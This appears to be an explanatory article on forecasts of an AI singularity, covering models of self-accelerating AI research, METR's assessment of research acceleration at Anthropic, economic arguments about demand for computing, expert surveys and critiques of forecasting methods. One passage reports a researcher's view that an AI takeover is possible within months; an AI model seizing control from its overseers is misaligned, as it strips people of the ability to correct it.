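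These figures assume that the forecaster knows the exponents, but uncertainty about λ − β has a much larger effect. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the basic equation reaches infinity after 19 months if the difference is 0.39, after 14 years if it is 0.039, and after 139 years if it is 0.0039. When a forecaster can't rule out values arbitrarily close to zero, the average waiting time is infinite, even if the difference is certain to be positive and the explosion is therefore certain to come.

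An observer would also need time to notice an explosion. Li and colleagues calculated how many improvements the observer would have to see to distinguish acceleration from a constant rate. If each improvement adds 10 percent and the observer accepts a 5 percent chance of error, their formula gives about 29. By then, roughly a year into the 19 months, the software would be about 15 times as good. The calculation assumes that the observer knows the normal rate of progress and sees every improvement as it happens, which outsiders cannot do. Li and colleagues stress that their examples are not forecasts of AI development.

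### Has the loop begun?

AI systems already do a large share of AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI completed 26 percent of its research work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. By mid-August, OpenAI measured 3.1 working days of AI agents' running time for every human working day. But Li and colleagues point out that such figures measure activity, and we can't determine the effective size of the workforce or the exponents from them.

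METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which led forecasters to revise their dates in November, is the best evidence on the speed of progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews, and examined data on test results, training compute, staff and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

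METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimate that the pace had roughly doubled rests on scores that rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models are.

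In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance causes about 80 percent of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

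The result applies only to well-specified tasks, but some news coverage omitted this limit. AP (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Outsiders cannot properly check the assessment because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress. On 10 November the company announced that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that a day earlier, Anthropic's report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold.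 The two conclusions are compatible because the report's covered only that model, while the announcement's concerned where the research is heading. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold, while agreeing that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

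A doubled pace over one year is good evidence that AI is speeding up research, but it does not show whether the speed-up is temporary or self-sustaining. In Jones's model, a one-time increase in the research workforce speeds up progress for a while, then the pace falls back as ideas get harder to find. For the speed-up to sustain itself, AI's contribution would have to keep growing fast enough to overcome that effect, even with no growth in human staff or compute. Chan and colleagues think that AI has not yet reached this point but is probably approaching it.

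Several years of acceleration would not prove that a mathematical singularity was coming. If A grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, 30 percent in the one after, and so on, it would grow roughly like e^(0.05t²). Ord points out that this is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity. He suggests that AI companies report how long each round takes, to show whether the rounds are getting shorter.

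### Would the economy follow?

Even an explosion in software might have a modest effect on the economy. William Nordhaus, who compiled the long series of computing prices, argued in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) that cheap computing can dominate economic growth only if it replaces other things easily enough, both in what people buy and in how companies produce it. If it does, the statistics should show productivity growing faster and faster, capital receiving a rising share of income, and computers and software making up a growing share of all capital.

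Most of his tests came out negative. Productivity growth in particular had slowed instead of speeding up. Capital's share of income had risen, as the theory requires, but so slowly that extending the trend put an economic singularity about a century away. His data end before companies began to use large language models widely, so the tests show that earlier computers had not set off accelerating growth, but they are weaker evidence about machines that can do research.

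The Australian economist John Quiggin had made a related argument 16 years earlier, in a review of Kurzweil's book posted as *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005). He returned to it in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) and reposted the review in November 2026 as *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026). The argument depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, which is the percentage increase in the amount of computing people buy when its price falls by 1 percent. In his introduction to the repost, Quiggin says this elasticity has been so close to one for decades that information technology's share of the economy has hardly changed.

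Suppose the price-performance of computing rises 49 percent a year and computing makes up 5 percent of the economy. If the elasticity is one, people buy 49 percent more computing each year for the same money, so its share stays at 5 percent and the extra computing adds about two percentage points a year to growth, however many times the price halves. If the elasticity is 1.5, spending on computing rises about 22 percent a year relative to everything else and overtakes the rest of the economy after about 15 years. If it is 0.5, the share shrinks, and further progress in computing adds less and less to growth.

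Recent spending looks like a break with the old pattern. Planned investment by the four largest buyers of AI computing grew 1.8-fold between 2025 and 2026, while price-performance rose about 1.5-fold a year. Taken at face value, these figures imply an elasticity of about 2.5. But the companies are investing because they expect future customers, and AI also became more useful, which raises demand at any price. Quiggin asks whether demand will grow fast enough to bring in the revenue the companies expect. He thinks it slightly more plausible that AI will transform fields such as programming and mathematics, leave others largely unchanged, and lose investors most of their money, though he says no one can be certain.

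He also accepts the main reply to his argument, that superintelligent agents would grow fast enough to take over the economy. For decades, computers mostly helped people do their jobs, so demand for them depended on how much help people wanted. A machine that can do a whole job competes with the worker on price. If the worker costs $50 an hour, an employer has no reason to buy the machine at $60 and a strong reason to buy it at $40, so a small fall in price can cause a huge rise in demand. Past demand for computing is therefore a poor guide to demand once machines cost less than workers. Workers' pay is more than half of world output, or over $60 trillion a year, about 80 times what the four companies plan to invest in 2026.

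This reply depends on how much of the work AI can do. If AI did nine tenths of all tasks at almost no cost and people moved to the remaining tenth, output could rise at most tenfold, assuming that every product still needed both kinds of task. Over 20 years, that would be growth of about 12 percent a year, several times the current rate, but it would end once people were all working on the tasks that AI could not do. Growth could keep accelerating only if AI kept taking over the remaining work, including experiments, construction and manufacturing, where Chan and colleagues expect even superhuman systems to face delays.

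## What do forecasters expect now, and why do they disagree?

In November 2026, some forecasters expected AI to take over AI research within about a year. Six months earlier, a panel of experts had put human-level AI at around 2050. Most forecast dates have moved earlier since 2020, but they still differ, partly because forecasters often answer different questions. Forecasters also disagree about how computing power turns into ability, and how quickly that ability changes society.

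### Surveys, panels and markets

AI Impacts ran the latest large survey of AI researchers in October 2023. It had 2,778 participants from six leading research venues, up from about 700 in a similar survey 14 months earlier. The 2023 respondents gave machines a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, a date 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that they also gave a 10 percent chance by 2027. These answers are now three years old and predate reasoning models.

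The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, as well as "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), participants spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote over 460,000 words in total explaining their answers.

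The panel's dates for human-level AI come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which panelists answered in April and May. The institute asked about a commercial AI system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065.

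The 2050 date leaves out the 20 percent chance that the event does not happen this century. With that chance included, the panel's figures imply a probability of roughly 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the probability does not pass 50 percent until the late 2050s.

Dates have moved much further on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. O'Neill and colleagues report that the median date for the first general AI system moved from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 in April 2026. Sarma and colleagues put the 2020 median at about 2070. They point out that Metaculus needs criteria that someone can check, which makes its target easier to reach than many definitions of human-level AI.

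Kurzweil still predicts human-level AI in 2029 and a millionfold expansion of human intelligence in 2045, according to *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* (Orf, 2026), a Popular Mechanics article that a Croatian newspaper reprinted in November. The statements it quotes date from about 2024.

| Forecaster | When | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2022 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2060 |
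| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers | 2022 | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2164 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2116 |
| Panel experts | Spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that human-level AI exists, if they do so before 2100 | 2050 |
| Superforecasters | Spring 2026 | Same as for the panel experts | 2047 |
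| Metaculus users | April 2026 | First general AI system | 2032 |
| Kurzweil | Since 1999 | Human-level AI | 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI does research better than a team of the best people | 2027 |

### How wording moves the date

AI researchers in the same 2023 survey expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047 but not to be able to automate every occupation until 2116. These dates should be close together, because an occupation consists of tasks. Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap to the fact that full automation also requires companies to deploy the machines. But AI Impacts asked when occupations would become automatable, which does not depend on deployment. People seem to imagine something harder when they think about whole jobs than about tasks.

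Sarma and colleagues add that asking about the same definition in different ways can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. They also confuse two definitions in one passage, where they attribute to the 2023 survey a much easier standard from an older survey. Under that standard, machines need only do most jobs as well as a typical person.

The panel's answers about AI's impact are also hard to reconcile with its dates for human-level AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how AI would rank by 2040 on a scale of technologies devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35 percent chance that AI would matter about as much as electricity, 24 percent that it would matter as much as agriculture, and 11 percent that it would rival the rise of humans. The last two add up to a 35 percent chance of a change at least as large as agriculture by 2040, well above the roughly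 20 percent chance of human-level AI by 2039 that the panel's dates imply. Either the experts think AI could transform society before it meets the institute's demanding definition of human-level AI, or their answers are inconsistent.

Another of the panel's results caused confusion because of how the institute asked the question. According to the discussion around *Introducing LEAP* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the institute first reported that experts gave a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. It had actually asked them what share of panelists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best. Someone certain that 23 out of 100 panelists would choose that scenario gives the same answer as someone who sees a 23 percent chance that all of them will, and otherwise none. The first person is sure that most panelists will not choose it, so the answer can't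 be converted into a probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected its report after readers objected.

Forecasts with early dates can be just as ambiguous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six things people mean by AI "timelines", including the date a system with certain abilities exists, its first physical effects, the point at which people can no longer change the outcome, and human extinction. These events could be years apart or follow each other quickly.

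### The premises behind the disagreement

Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and think mid-century is much too late for a singularity. Falling chip prices hardly matter over such a short period. Their forecast depends on AI speeding up the research that produces better AI.

METR's November assessment persuaded others too. Mowshowitz reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers an AI takeover possible within six to twelve months. This is a change for Christiano, who argued in 2018 that the transition would be gradual, with world output doubling over four years before it doubled in one. Mowshowitz agrees that the dates should be earlier, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He warns that small differences in acceleration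 can produce large differences in the date.

Kurzweil also expects human-level AI soon, by 2029, but he puts the singularity 16 years later, in 2045. That gap makes sense if growth stays steadily exponential and engineers need time to connect brains to computers. But if AI that matches the best researchers can quickly design its successors, the singularity should come before 2045, even if human-level AI doesn't arrive until 2029. People who accept his 2029 date can therefore still disagree with him about 2045, either because they expect AI to speed up its own development more than he does or because they doubt that the trend in computing prices can support his forecast.

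Others expect progress to slow as spending reaches its limits. In a 2025 model by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, slower growth in computing delays AI that can do month-long software tasks by four years at 50 percent reliability and by seven at 80 percent. Even forecasters who expect superintelligence early accept part of this argument. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was running at 65 percent of the pace in their scenario. At that rate, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow, which would push these dates back unless research done by AI made up for it. The two sides differ mainly over whether AI will greatly speed up its own development before budgets stop growing.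 If Quiggin is right to doubt demand for AI, budgets could stop growing sooner than companies plan.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun questions whether more computing will be enough to produce human-level AI. According to Sarma and colleagues, he thinks language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world, sensory contact with it, and the ability to plan. In 2024 LeCun said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. AI agents that complete day-long software projects are evidence against the claim that language models cannot plan. They are weaker evidence about what AI can do in the physical world, where mistakes are harder to detect and undo.

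In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep growing quickly and its effects to be transformative, but they think the pace of those effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. They take automated AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence, partly because AI does far better on work with checkable answers than on open-ended work. They want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

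The table shows which premises each position depends on. A dash means that the premise is not central to it.

| Position | Chip prices | Spending | Computing into ability | Feedback through AI research | Ability into social change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Must keep falling exponentially | – | Yes | Gradual | Fast, through links to the brain |
| Lifland and colleagues | – | Growth likely to slow | Yes | Strong and already under way | Fast |
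| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | – | Slower growth delays progress | Yes | Left out | – |
| LeCun | – | – | Not with language models alone | – | – |
| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan | – | – | Yes, especially on checkable work | Possible, with an open outcome | Slower than ability |

### How quickly would ability change society?

The history of electrification supports Kapoor and his colleagues. Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after companies began to adopt electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had also reorganised the work. Early evidence on AI was similar. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. Economists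 in Denmark found that chatbots had almost no effect on the country's labour market through early 2024.

This evidence is about much weaker systems than those of late 2026, and software spreads faster than electric motors did. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. People who expect rapid change also argue that a capable enough AI could do much of the reorganising itself, by learning how a company works and solving the problems that hold up its adoption. Regulators, construction and customers who don't trust it would still cause delays.

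Forecasters disagree about AI's effect on society partly because they assume different levels of AI ability. O'Neill and colleagues note that economists with low estimates of AI's effect on growth usually consider only recent models such as GPT-4, while AI researchers with high estimates assume human-level AI. An economist could predict a small effect from GPT-4 and an enormous one from a machine that can do every office job, without changing their view of how technology spreads.

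Forecasters also disagree about AI's economic effects even when they assume the same AI abilities. For *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters to predict what would follow from several hypothetical results in automating AI research. They remained divided over whether this automation would transform the economy. The study was a pilot, too small to measure how common each view is.

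### The tradition of inevitable exponentials

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a historical study, argues that the debate is less technical than it looks. It traces claims of unstoppable acceleration to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction. Adams later extended the law to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

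Fisher and Severini find the same reasoning in Vinge, who wrote in 1983 that the singularity was more certain than the technical processes that would bring it about, and then in Kurzweil. They also find it in writers who avoid the word "singularity", such as Sam Altman and Mustafa Suleyman, now head of Microsoft AI. Altman predicted "Moore's Law for everything" in 2021, and Suleyman's 2023 book *The Coming Wave* treats exponential progress as inherent in technology.

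More cautious authors give probabilities instead. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and used expert surveys to support a mid-century date. Fisher and Severini reply that the surveys may only have collected the same beliefs. In one survey, only 31 percent of the people approached answered, and about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences run by the survey's organisers.

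According to Fisher and Severini, anyone who calls the transformation inevitable has to show that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, that long historical trends will continue, and that innovation will outpace the new obstacles it meets. They think nobody can prove these claims scientifically. They also criticise sceptics who assume that every trend follows an S-curve. Modis, for example, used one to predict that internet use would level off at about 72 percent of the population, but in the United States it has reached about 92 percent.

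This is a strong objection to calling a singularity inevitable, but a weaker one to forecasts that give probabilities. A prediction can be right even if many similar ones have failed. What counts as real intelligence also matters less than Fisher and Severini suggest, because a machine that does a researcher's work can speed up research whether or not philosophers call it intelligent. Since they wrote, METR and others have begun to measure feedback in AI research directly, so at least one of the disputed premises is now partly testable.

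Belief in the forecasts can also help make them come true. Fisher and Severini argue that companies and governments that expect human-level AI will race to build it first. Moore described his own law as "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because chipmakers knew they would fall behind if they did not keep up with the curve. Investors in AI have heard the forecasts too, so their investment is not fully independent evidence that human-level AI is near.

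### Do the advances of 2025 and 2026 vindicate extrapolation?

Forecasters who extended recent trends predicted 2025 benchmark scores well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecasts in one survey were mostly right on five benchmarks related to AI research. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the same forecasters underestimated revenue growth and overestimated public attention to AI. Their median forecast for when AI would surpass people at every cognitive task was 2030. One year of mostly accurate benchmark forecasts is modest support for that date, because scores can rise as predicted without showing how much further AI has to go.

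Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected slower progress and were often too cautious. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 33 percent of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, although the problems change over time and later sets may be harder.

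The experts' forecast for METR's time horizon became outdated almost as quickly. In spring 2026, they expected the longest horizon at 80 percent reliability to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert also expected AI to reach eight hours by 2030. Getting there from 3.1 hours would take 1.4 more doublings, or about eight months if the horizon doubles every 170 days.

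These results favour extrapolation over expert caution, at least for a year or two ahead and for work with checkable answers. But the successful forecasts extended trends in what AI can do, while the classic mid-century forecasts extended the trend in the price of computing. If computing per dollar grows 49 percent a year, a fixed budget buys about 11 times as much after six years. Training compute grew about 10,000-fold between 2020 and 2026, mostly because companies spent more, so a forecast based only on price would have missed nearly all of this growth. Better algorithms added further gains.

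Kurzweil's defenders can answer that his law always covered more than chips. He expected success to attract investment and each generation of technology to help build the next, which fairly describes AI companies that use their models for research. That general picture has held up better than his price formula, but he did not use it to calculate his dates. His calculation for 2045 kept spending at a trillion dollars a year and relied on falling prices for further growth in computing power.

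The acceleration of 2026 only partly supports extrapolation, because a straight line through earlier results would not have predicted it. Even Lifland and his colleagues, whose model included feedback, had thought such a large speed-up by November very unlikely. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December by their group, the AI Futures Project, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Within 11 months, the group was expecting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

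Slower growth in spending would help separate the explanations. If AI keeps improving at the same pace, feedback and better algorithms are probably the main causes. If progress slows with spending, the recent trend depended on budgets and will be a poor guide to the 2030s.

### How good is the field of forecasting?

Nobody has a track record of predicting human-level AI, because it happens only once and most people agree that it has not happened yet. Sarma and colleagues, who reviewed the field's methods in April 2026, doubt that skill at short-term questions carries over to this one. In a tournament on existential risk, superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured discussion. There is no evidence on whether to give more weight to AI researchers, who know the technology, or to superforecasters, who know how to forecast.

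Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing and investment, and the general shift towards earlier dates, as robust signals, but they give specific dates a low rating. They call a signal robust if it is consistent and reasonably independent, so a high rating does not show that the signal predicts human-level AI accurately. Agreement between methods may also be weaker evidence than it looks, because many forecasters know each other, use the same data and read the same models.

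The measurements behind the forecasts have problems too. Companies tune their models to well-known tests, and some test questions end up in the training data. On one popular benchmark, GPT-4 correctly guessed a missing answer option 57 percent of the time, which suggests it may have seen the questions. OpenAI paid for a difficult mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only when OpenAI announced its o3 model's results.

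The review has weaknesses. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers then checked and revised it. It still repeats Armstrong and Sotala's finding that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, although the pair had accepted years earlier that the comparison was mistaken. The mistake does not affect the review's main conclusions, but it shows how easily an error can go uncorrected in a field where few people check each other's work.

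Sarma and colleagues want independent teams to rebuild the influential models and test their assumptions. They also want forecasters to predict intermediate steps and to say how their dates would change under different policies or levels of investment. Most of all, they want better data on how much AI speeds up AI research, which only AI companies can supply. METR's November assessment was a start, but much of its evidence is still secret, so outside forecasters cannot check the number that changed their forecasts the most.
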